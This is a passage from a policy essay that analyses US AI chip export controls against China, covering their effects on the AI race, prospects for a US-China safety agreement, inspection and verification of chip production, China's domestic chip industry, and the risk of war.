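None of this is conclusive. The controls also hold down Chinese spending, so we can infer little about ambition from modest budgets. Some executives are openly ambitious. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described artificial superintelligence as the company's goal. Anthropic also points out that the Chinese military is already buying AI systems and regards them as a way to overtake American forces. Chinese companies and the military can pursue these aims without the government having decided to reach superintelligence first, but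 the aims may easily lead to that decision.

If the controls were intensifying the race, China's policy should have changed after they were tightened. The evidence of such a change is thin and mostly concerns chips. China launched its national chip fund in 2014, and in 2017, five years before the first controls, it set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The fund's third round, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), came in May 2024, seven months after BIS tightened the rules, and was about as large as the first two combined. But the second round had come in 2019, so a third was due anyway. Beijing's quickest response was to retaliate a day after the December 2024 rule by banning exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in electronics, to the United States.

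*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers adapted to the restrictions by building models that need less compute. It also suggests that the restrictions may have increased the value of models that people can run and modify locally. Adapting in this way is different from racing to build superintelligence.

I suspect the controls have so far done more to lengthen the American lead than to harden China's determination to reach superintelligence first. I am not confident of this, because China's retaliation shows that hostility has grown, and its government could be running a secret programme. I would change my mind if I learned that China was running a state frontier project or had ordered its laboratories to stop publishing research.

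Chinese laboratories have started to withhold the weights of some of their best models, which could be an early sign of such a change or could reflect caution and commercial motives. Either way, American officials would know less about China's progress. When they lacked similar information about the Soviet Union in the 1950s, they overestimated how many missiles it had.

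## Do the controls help or hinder a US-China safety agreement?

A slowdown in AI development lasting years would require China to accept limits too. Supporters of the export controls think the restrictions give Beijing a reason to accept, while critics think they make Beijing less likely to trust anything Washington proposes.

### The case for leverage

People who work on export controls often compare them to weapons in an arms negotiation, which a country would be foolish to give up before talks begin instead of as part of a treaty. On this view, China will agree to limit its AI only if the alternative looks worse, and a race will look worse if China is losing. If Washington first let Chinese developers buy all the chips they wanted, Beijing would have little reason to agree to limits. Proponents also argue that the diplomatic damage is already done, so lifting the controls would give up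 the advantage without restoring trust.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose using trade more broadly as pressure. They expect China to reject any deal on pacing AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore want the United States to seek a mutual deal and be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get one.

A threat to restrict trade can help secure a safety agreement only if Beijing believes that trade will shrink if it refuses and will not shrink if it agrees. The current controls make it easy to believe that refusing would reduce trade, but give Beijing little reason to believe that agreeing would protect trade. For example, none of the conditions on H200 sales requires China to limit its AI development.

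Washington could also offer to sell China more chips if it accepted limits. So far it has traded this access for other things. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD got permission to resume sales of some AI chips to China in return for giving the Treasury 15% of the revenue, according to Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026). Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that by the end of that year the administration was holding back new controls, even as a response to Chinese cyberespionage, for fear of upsetting a trade truce. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* warns that bargaining over controls in trade deals could undermine their long-term credibility. If Chinese negotiators can hope to get chips in return for money or calmer trade relations, they will not offer data centre inspections for them.

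It is also unclear how much Beijing wants the chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November of a "paucity of orders" for H200s. Chinese developers rushed to rent foreign chips that month, but the government, which would have to sign a safety agreement, has been restricting imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes the related objection that controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

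### The case for trust

Critics reply that the United States already has plenty of ways to put pressure on China, while the two countries trust each other little, so adding more pressure is not worth losing some of that trust.

The Chinese government teaches that foreign powers exploited the country for a century because it had fallen behind in technology, and it has promised never to let that happen again. Rules that deliberately keep China behind easily fit that account. Chinese officials have also treated the controls themselves as a problem for AI governance. In October 2023, a day after BIS announced tighter chip limits, Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to remain under human control and opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". At the first US-China government talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegation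 complained about American restrictions. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, said in Paris in February 2025 that worsening relations were damaging joint efforts to manage AI's risks.

The controls could also make genuine safety proposals look like a pretext. Suppose American negotiators propose a limit on the compute anyone may use to train a model. If Americans have spent years describing chip controls as a safety measure, Chinese officials may assume the limit is another way to keep them behind.

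Zilan Qian objected to calling the controls a safety measure, partly because she thought confusing the two was hurting the cause of AI safety in China and elsewhere. According to a reply, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, she described American researchers who shared their work on controls with Chinese nationals or assumed they would support it. The reply accepts that these researchers were foolish and that an antagonised China will be less willing to take safety advice, but argues that controls don't rule out engagement, because different organisations can do each. RAND, a research institute, works on controls, while METR and Concordia, which works on AI safety in China, talk to Chinese developers. Chinese companies and officials also have their own reasons to fear a catastrophe.

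Chinese and Western scientists have still cooperated on AI safety under the controls. In March 2024, the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined Western colleagues in Beijing in calling for "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval. But scientists can sign a statement without giving anything up. A government that accepts limits has to trust another government, and good relations with METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, don't help Beijing predict what the US Commerce Department, which administers the controls, will do.

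Even the reply concedes that keeping Chinese developers from building frontier models hampered engagement unnecessarily, because its author did not think the models of the time were dangerous. It suggests refusing to sell chips to China but letting Chinese companies rent them widely, with some monitoring. The US did roughly the opposite in 2026, licensing H200 sales in January and restricting rentals in November.

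Supporters of the controls say that easing them would be pointless if the damage to trust were permanent. Critics think it is only partly permanent. A country that withdraws a hostile measure is trusted less than one that never took it, but more than one that keeps it in place. China and the United States fought each other in Korea in the early 1950s, and Congress granted China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, though that took half a century, and few people expect to have that long to reach an agreement on AI. The loosening of January 2026 was not encouraging either, since Beijing responded to the offer of H200s by buying very few. But it was a poor test, because Washington took a 25% cut of the sales and could withdraw the offer at any time.

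### What each side would have to give up

A simple calculation can account for both leverage and trust. Suppose two countries consider a deal that puts the same limits on both. Each values the deal at *A* if the other side keeps it and at 0 if the other side cheats, and each values continuing to race at *R*. If a country thinks the other will keep the deal with probability *q*, it prefers the deal when *qA* is greater than *R*, so its trust, *q*, must be greater than *R*/*A*.

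The figures below are illustrative and use *A* = 0.8 for both countries. In the last row, both governments have come to believe that a race has a 40% chance of ending in a catastrophe worth 0 to everyone.

| Situation | Value of racing to China | Trust China needs | Value of racing to the US | Trust the US needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.4 | 50% | 0.6 | 75% |
| Controls | 0.3 | 38% | 0.7 | 88% |
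| Controls, and both fear catastrophe | 0.18 | 23% | 0.42 | 53% |

Controls make racing less attractive to China, so China needs less trust to accept a deal. This leverage argument is correct but incomplete, because the controls may also reduce China's trust. If they reduce it from 50% to 35%, China would turn down a deal that it would barely have accepted without them.

The controls also affect how willing the United States is to make a deal, though this gets less attention. An equal deal would require it to give up its lead, and the more effective the controls, the larger that lead would be. A president with the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would find it much harder to defend a treaty that let China catch up than a president with a six-month lead would. The United States could ask for an unequal deal instead, but Goldstein and Salib think China would refuse a permanent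 one. China might accept a deal that froze the gap for a year or two and then set equal limits.

Fear of catastrophe makes both countries more willing to agree, whereas the controls make one more willing and the other less. If that is right, an alarming incident or convincing safety research could improve the chances of an agreement more than any change in chip policy. The accidents of summer 2026 may already have had some of this effect. By September, worries about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

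### Do rivals agree only when they are equal?

Some critics of the controls argue that rivals sign arms treaties only once they are roughly equal, so keeping China behind prevents a treaty. The Cold War offers some support for this view. In January 1964, when the United States had several times as many missiles as the Soviet Union, President Johnson proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal. Formal talks began only in November 1969, when the two countries had about the same number of land-based intercontinental missiles. They signed the first agreement limiting such missiles in May 1972.

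China has behaved similarly over nuclear weapons. In 2020 the first Trump administration wanted China to join its nuclear arms talks with Russia. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese Foreign Ministry, answered that China would gladly take part once the United States cut its arsenal to the size of China's.

Leaders dislike unequal treaties too. The 1972 agreement allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers because the United States was ahead in bombers and warheads per missile. Congress responded by asking that any future treaty not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union.

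Rivals have also reached agreements without parity. In 1963 the United States had six or seven times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union when the two agreed, with Britain, to stop testing them in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Parity may therefore matter less when a treaty bans a dangerous practice than when it limits how strong each side can be. A ban on connecting untested AI models to the internet would be more like the 1963 treaty, while a ceiling on AI capabilities would be more like Johnson's freeze.

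The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a harder case for the parity theory, because it did fix naval strength, and Japan accepted a limit on battleships of 60% of the American and British tonnage. Japan knew that the United States could outbuild it, which is the situation supporters of chip controls want to create for China. In return, the Americans and British promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Japanese nationalists resented the ratio from the start, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. The limits held for about 14 years. An AI treaty that lasted that long might be enough if researchers used the time well.

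The missile talks of the 1980s show how long pressure can take to work. NATO began deploying new American missiles in Europe in 1983, partly to get the Soviet Union to remove its own, and Soviet negotiators promptly walked out. They returned in 1985, and in 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, though the Soviet Union had about twice as many to destroy. Supporters of pressure count this as a success. Critics point out that Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime, and that a different Soviet leader might have responded differently.

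These cases are few, and each has several possible explanations. Still, they show that agreement does not require parity. They also suggest that the side that is behind will resist a permanent freeze on its position unless it is convinced that it cannot catch up. Chinese developers who are four to eight months behind have little reason to believe that.

### What happened in 2026

A few days before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Campbell judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (2026) that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation. The outcome roughly matched that assessment. The two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

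Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the terms left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. The White House also announced that both governments would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese State Council's version, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still called it AI.

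On 16 November, three days before the leaders were to meet again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced the rule restricting Chinese companies' access to rented chips. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called such practices "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry said the restrictions departed from the consensus the two leaders had reached, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

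The meeting went ahead and was friendly. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention chips. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews's *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Even so, the two agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

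The next day Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that AI should not launch major military actions without human involvement. He told CNBC that competition between the countries would not affect this understanding. He also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work.

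The controls have not made all dialogue impossible. China was still talking about AI safety within a week of a severe new control. Earlier, in November 2023, it signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks two weeks after BIS tightened the chip limits. A year later, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) treats that agreement as a starting point for wider cooperation.

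The controls may even have made Beijing more eager to talk. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, argued in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls", and that Chinese officials blamed the latest curbs on divisions within the US administration. This gave Xi an incentive to stay on good terms with Trump. It also gives Washington some leverage, but so far that has produced only friendlier relations and general statements, not limits on Chinese AI.

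The controls may still harm negotiations. Nothing the two governments agreed in 2026 required either to stop a training run, admit an inspector or give up a chip, and distrust matters most when an agreement requires such concessions. Critics can also point out that the September dialogue took place after Washington had loosened the rules on chip sales. And Beijing may only have postponed its response. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium and other critical minerals to the United States was due to expire later in November, and the trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

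China has halted safety talks to punish the United States before. It broke off military and climate talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan, and suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. It has not yet done the same with AI talks over the chip controls, which suggests that Beijing considers the controls less serious than disputes over Taiwan, or AI talks more useful than the ones it halted.

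The clearest obstacle in Shenzhen was that the American president did not want binding rules. Neither leverage over China nor more Chinese trust can produce an agreement that Washington is not seeking. No serious negotiation has taken place, so the effect of the controls on one remains untested.

### Can verification replace trust?

Verification would let each country check that the other was keeping its promises, so each could rely less on trust. In the calculation above, inspections raise *q* by making cheating easier to catch. Inspectors would have to catch it early enough for the other country to respond.

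Hardware is the easiest thing to check. Each country could declare its large data centres and let inspectors count the chips. Developers could also save copies of a model at intervals during training. To find out what the chips had been used for, inspectors could then repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and see whether they got the same results. This method works only for declared chips and would not help inspectors find hidden ones.

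Hidden chips would be a serious problem because a dangerous project may need few of them. About 30,000 H100s could train a model like most of Anthropic's 2026 releases within months. That is only 1% of Chinese developers' compute and less than 0.2% of American developers'. Inspectors could therefore account for 99% of the compute in each country and still miss such a project. The chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts, no more than many factories, so satellites might not reveal them. A ceiling on very large training runs would be easier to verify, but it would be less useful if better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

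The controls make this counting harder in one respect, because smugglers try to avoid creating the records of who bought which chips that legal sales produce. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers have brought enough chips into China for more than 20 clusters of the size described above. Nvidia's own audit of Megaspeed failed to find many of the chips, and foreign inspectors in China would probably do worse.

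Enforcing the controls may also produce tools that an agreement could use. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay where they are authorised to be. The same technology could track chips in both countries under a treaty. But Chinese officials already distrust it. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed tracking exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. China would find it easier to accept a tracking device that both governments had designed and could examine than one that Washington imposed to enforce an embargo.

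Verification requires some trust, since inspectors learn things a government would rather hide. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but Washington asked for seven inspections a year to check for underground tests, and Moscow, fearing espionage, would allow no more than three. They banned only the tests they could detect from a distance. The SALT I agreement of 1972 also relied on satellites, and large-scale inspections on each other's territory came only with the INF Treaty of 1987. An agreement with no verification can be worse. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which provided for no inspections, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme.

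AI developers have even more to fear from inspectors than missile builders did. Counting a country's missiles does not teach an inspector how to build one, but seeing how a laboratory trains its best model might reveal the method. American companies would worry about this at least as much as Chinese ones, because they are ahead. Negotiators could reduce this risk by limiting inspections to the amount of computing and the results of safety tests. Inspectors would still need to know roughly how many chips each country has, which will be harder for outsiders to establish as China makes a larger share of its own chips.

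## Do the controls create a Chinese chip industry that no agreement can reach?

Critics often combine the claims that the controls make China build its own chip industry sooner and that, once it has one, no AI agreement can use chip supply to limit what China does. Either claim could be true without the other. China might have built the industry just as quickly without the controls, and inspectors might be able to track Chinese-made chips about as well as imported ones.

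### Did the controls speed up the drive for self-reliance?

China's government was trying to replace foreign chips long before October 2022. It set up a national fund in 2014 to invest in chip factories, designers and toolmakers, and in 2015 it made chips a priority of Made in China 2025, its plan for moving into advanced manufacturing. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from FDD, a Washington think tank that supports the controls, cites these policies to argue that the controls did not cause this effort, since American restrictions on semiconductors only began to take shape after 2019.

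FDD is right about where the policy came from, but most critics claim only that the controls sped it up. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that a shortage of American chips gives Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, a bigger market and so more reason to invest, but it doesn't estimate how much more. The national fund's large third round of state funding in 2024 doesn't show whether the controls sped up the policy either, because it was due anyway.

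The clearest change since 2022 is that Chinese AI companies are buying more Chinese chips. Before the controls, the state paid for factories, but these companies mostly bought from Nvidia, whose chips were better. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimates that domestic AI chips will go from 17% of the Chinese market in 2023 to 55% in 2027, according to Forkast. In May 2026 Jensen Huang said Nvidia had "largely conceded" that market to Huawei. By the autumn Huawei's Eric Xu was claiming that its Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Xu was relying on Huawei's own data, and sales are weak evidence of whose chips are better when two governments are keeping Nvidia out of the market.

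New customers also help Huawei improve its software, which is one of its main weaknesses. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI expects that as the controls push more work onto Ascend, Chinese laboratories will find such faults and Huawei will fix them. Nvidia built much of its own advantage this way. Chinese laboratories still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

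### Protected customers, restricted factories

The controls affect Chinese chipmakers in opposite ways. Restrictions on chips remove their strongest competitor, while restrictions on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limit how much they can make. If *D* is the number of chips customers want from domestic makers and *K* is the number those makers can produce, sales are the smaller of the two:

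*Q* = min(*D*, *K*)

In 2026 the limit was *K*. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers raised their prices by 20% to 50% in September as memory became more expensive. Sales at one of them, Cambricon, fell short of expectations because it could not get enough chips. Under these conditions, keeping Nvidia out raises Chinese makers' prices but does little to raise their output that year. It may raise output later, if they spend the extra profit on new factories.

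While Huawei can sell everything it makes, selling American chips to China would do little to hold it back. Imports of Nvidia's H200 would add to China's computing power and take almost nothing away from Huawei's production. McGuire calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. The case for selling becomes stronger once Chinese factories catch up with demand, which Bernstein expects by 2028, because Huawei would then have to compete for customers.

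The controls have probably made China more self-reliant in AI chips but left it with less computing power. Without them, Huawei would probably have kept ordering chips from TSMC, as it did until Washington cut it off in 2020, and other Chinese companies would have kept buying from Nvidia.

### How much can Huawei make?

In December 2025, McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, estimated that Huawei would make 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These widely repeated figures were meant as a high case. McGuire doubled the most generous public estimates of Huawei's production, assuming two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. With more ordinary assumptions, McGuire's estimate was under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. The percentage falls even as Huawei's output grows because Nvidia is making more chips and improving each one faster.

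Later evidence is close to McGuire's high case for 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips this year, equal to about 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia. Huawei's output would be a little under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most about 6%. But most of the 1.5 million chips do not contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

| Huawei chips made in 2026 | Number | Memory |
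|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Earlier output depended on foreign suppliers too. TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies (the silicon pieces that do the calculating) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the rules. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted memory sales in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

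Bernstein's forecast that domestic capacity will exceed Chinese demand by 2028 differs from these numbers partly because they compare different things. Huawei could supply half of a small Chinese market and still make only a few per cent of what Nvidia sells worldwide. But McGuire disagrees with the forecast itself, and expects Chinese demand to grow much faster than supply, worsening the shortage. The price rises in September are better evidence for that view than for an approaching surplus. Nvidia disagrees with McGuire. A spokesperson told The Wire China that China's ability to produce competitive AI systems at scale "is a fact", a claim that helps Nvidia's case for being allowed to sell there.

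### Memory and lithography

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, can probably print enough dies. A factory prints many dies at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 wafers a month with its advanced methods in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that Huawei could get millions of dies a month from 20,000 wafers or fewer. SMIC's total capacity is much larger, but most of it is for older kinds of chips.

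SMIC doesn't publish its *yield*, the share of dies that work, for these methods. Huawei's latest design suggests that it is low, because the dies in the Ascend 950 have about 40% less area than those in the Ascend 910C, and smaller dies are more likely to work. In a standard approximation, a die of area *A* works with probability e^(−*dA*), where *d* is the density of defects. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a figure chosen only for illustration, the change would raise the yield from about 26% to 45%. The Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic power of Nvidia's 2022 H100. That is less than the 910C, which it replaces, partly because its dies are smaller.

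Memory is the tighter limit. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was due to start limited production of HBM3E, a type used in recent AI chips, by the end of 2026. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E works, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation. CXMT is going ahead because its customers cannot get enough of anything better. It is also expanding, from about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 to a forecast 100,000 in 2028.

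Lithography will probably hold China back the longest. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it prints its finest patterns through repeated exposures on older deep-ultraviolet machines, which is slower and more expensive. Even those older machines mostly come from abroad. *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that a Shanghai company has delivered its first five advanced deep-ultraviolet machines and that Chinese factories were testing them in July. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares this rate of five a year with about 130 at ASML and adds that a Chinese EUV prototype has not yet made any chips.

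In October the start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype of the light source for an EUV machine and promised a commercial version in three to five years. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist in Seoul, thinks such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. But the ten-year figure is a guess, and foreigners could easily underestimate a well-funded programme that keeps much of its work secret.

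### Beijing's own restrictions

Beijing has also kept American chips out. After President Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 in August 2025, Chinese state media and officials warned companies not to rely on them, and the government restricted imports. McGuire took this as a bargaining tactic to get better chips. The United States offered the much stronger H200 that December, but Beijing again held back from importing it.

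In July 2026, Chinese officials told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they applied for permission and explained why they needed them. The total might stay below 200,000, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) explains that Washington had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 for each company, but Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland. By November, hundreds of thousands of H200s were unused in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them in, according to *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны* (2026) in the Russian trade publication CNews.

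Beijing seems to be rationing the H200, though it could be holding out for a better chip. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training chips while still aiming for self-sufficiency. Its longer-term plans fit that explanation. A draft plan for a $295 billion national network of data centres would have 80% of the chips come from Chinese makers, according to *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026).

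Beijing can refuse to depend on American chips, which is a problem for anyone who wants to sell them to China to keep it dependent. The protected market for Chinese chips is therefore partly Beijing's own doing, but American controls probably contributed, since Beijing discouraged purchases of Nvidia's AI chips only after Washington had shown that it would cut off the supply.

It is also unclear whether Beijing would reverse course if Washington lifted the controls. Beijing had been pushing companies toward domestic chips while the H200 was still on offer. When H200 shipments stopped in November, a Chinese industry analyst said a long halt could speed up that shift, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

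### What an agreement would need chip supply for

If the United States and China agreed to limit the computing power used to train AI, they could use the chip supply to help count chips, find the data centres that hold them, and punish a country that broke the agreement. Chinese chip production would affect some of these uses more than others.

| Task | If China imports its chips | If China makes its own |
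|---|---|---|
| Count chips | Use the records of a few foreign makers and sellers | Use Chinese factory records, checked by inspectors |
| Find data centres | Use satellites, electricity records and tracking built into chips | Satellites and electricity records still work, but tracking requires Chinese makers' cooperation |
| Punish a violator | Stop selling it chips | Stop selling it machines, parts and materials, which works more slowly |

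Domestic chip production weakens punishment most. Cutting off chips works slowly even against an importer, because a country keeps the chips it already has. If a country's stock of chips was set to double in a year, and two thirds of the new chips were to come from abroad, a complete cut-off would leave it with a third fewer chips than expected at the end of the year. If only a tenth were to come from abroad, it would have 5% fewer, which would hardly deter a government that thought it was about to win an AI race.

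Foreign suppliers would still have some leverage over the factories. McGuire told Mallaby, in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, that chipmaking equipment is the main foundation of the controls, because five companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan make most of the advanced machines. A Chinese factory that lost access to spare parts and maintenance would become less productive, but perhaps only after months or years. The suppliers' leverage shrinks further each time China replaces an imported machine with one of its own.

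The chokepoint matters mainly when Beijing refuses to sign an agreement or breaks one. If Beijing wants an agreement to work, it can open its factories to inspectors. If it doesn't, outsiders couldn't get a full count of its chips from import records alone, because some chips are smuggled. Homemade chips might make Beijing more willing to sign, since it would have less reason to fear that Washington would cut off its supply afterward. So the second claim is only partly right. A Chinese chip industry makes it much harder to force limits on China, but has less effect on whether two willing governments could check each other's compliance.

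### Could inspectors watch the factories?

The usual reply to fears about a Chinese chip industry is that chip factories are few, large and hard to hide, which is true of the most advanced ones. They cost billions of dollars, use a lot of power and very pure water, and need machines that only a few companies make. Epoch AI projects that just two Chinese companies will supply Huawei's domestic HBM through 2028. Stationing inspectors at a handful of factories would be far easier than searching a country for hidden chips.

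Inspectors would have to be extremely accurate, though. A cluster of 30,000 H100s could train a model like most of Anthropic's 2026 releases. A secret cluster would need roughly 60,000 Ascend 950s, each with two dies, to match it. A wafer holds about 140 dies of that size, so if half the dies worked, the secret cluster would need around 1,700 wafers, less than the roughly 2,000 that SMIC's advanced factories can process in a day.

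A factory could hide that many chips without hiding any wafers by overstating how many dies had failed. If CXMT told inspectors that its yield was 20% when it was 30%, it would have 50% more good memory chips than it declared. Counting the wafers going in would not prevent this, so inspectors would need to watch the factory test its chips and destroy the bad ones.

Counting HBM would not be enough either. Few companies make it and nearly all the best AI chips need it, but half of Huawei's 2026 chips use other memory. These chips are designed for the stage when a model processes the user's request and are less suited to work that moves a lot of data, but a government that wanted to avoid inspection could still find uses for them.

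Chinese chipmakers also have a reason unrelated to AI to keep inspectors out. SMIC is under American sanctions, and Huawei has used smuggled memory. Inspectors who examined the companies' inventories and machines closely enough to count chips would see evidence of how they had evaded the controls. An agreement would therefore probably need to protect the companies from punishment for past purchases, or stop inspectors from sharing what they saw.

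The same problems would arise outside China. Beijing would want the same access to the Taiwanese factories that make Nvidia's chips, where a cluster of this size would be an even smaller fraction of production. A secret project could also use chips already smuggled into China, which were not made in Chinese factories. Factory inspections would be most useful for limiting the total number of new chips, and could not by themselves rule out a single secret project.

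### How long will the chokepoint last?

The answer depends on what the chokepoint is meant to prevent. If the aim is to stop China from training any model as capable as those of 2026, it is already too late. The 240,000 Ascend chips that Huawei is making this year with Chinese HBM are equivalent to about 120,000 H100s, enough on paper for four clusters the size of 30,000 H100s each. Huawei's weak software makes large training runs harder in practice, but Chinese labs are unlikely to keep failing as DeepSeek did with R2.

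The chokepoint should keep China from matching American computing power until at least 2030. Epoch AI tested a case that is optimistic for China, in which Chinese factories devote 18 times as many wafers to HBM at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, still no more than 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. That would leave China far behind in a race, but it would also make an agreement that relied on withholding chips almost unworkable, because China could add enough computing power each year for hundreds of clusters of 30,000 H100s, whatever foreign governments did.

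Foreign control of chipmaking machines should last longer, probably into the early or middle 2030s. It could end sooner if a Chinese EUV machine works, or if China makes enough older types of machine to expand production without EUV. It will also weaken gradually, since Chinese toolmakers have progressed much further in steps such as etching than in lithography. An agreement that depends on foreign control of Chinese supply would therefore have the next four or five years to take effect, and would need inspections of Chinese factories in place by the end of that period.

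Afterwards, a third country that wanted chips could choose between American and Chinese suppliers. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), Huawei is already exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt and plans to sell its next chip, the Ascend 960, from 2027. In November, BIS began requiring licences for Malaysia, among other countries, which gives buyers there a reason to consider Chinese chips. Brookings adds that Huawei already sells phones and other devices throughout Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, so many customers know the company.

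Huawei has few AI chips to export yet. McGuire estimates that the 35,000 Nvidia chips Washington planned to approve for the United Arab Emirates in 2025 had as much computing power as half of all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year. As long as Chinese companies are short of chips, every Ascend chip Huawei exports is one they cannot use. Beijing might still allow some exports for diplomatic reasons, but China could not replace American supply worldwide before the 2030s unless its production grew much faster than Epoch AI expects.

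The US government claims some authority even over those exports. In May 2025 BIS warned that companies using certain Ascend chips could be breaking American law, because Huawei had probably designed or made the chips with American technology. That claim will become harder to make as Chinese tools replace American ones. Once Huawei has chips to spare, a reckless developer in a third country that is refused chips by either the United States or China could buy them from the other. Restricting such a developer would then require both governments to refuse it chips.

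## Do the controls make war more or less likely?

A war between the United States and China could be a global catastrophe in itself, and it would end any cooperation on AI. Even a small change in the chance of such a war could therefore matter more than a few months' delay to Chinese models. *Against racing to AGI* lists preventive war as one of five ways AI development could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. If governments believe that the winner of an AI race will dominate everyone else, a government that is behind has a reason to attack before the race ends, especially if the leader can't credibly promise to hold back.

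### Trade, expectations and shifts in power

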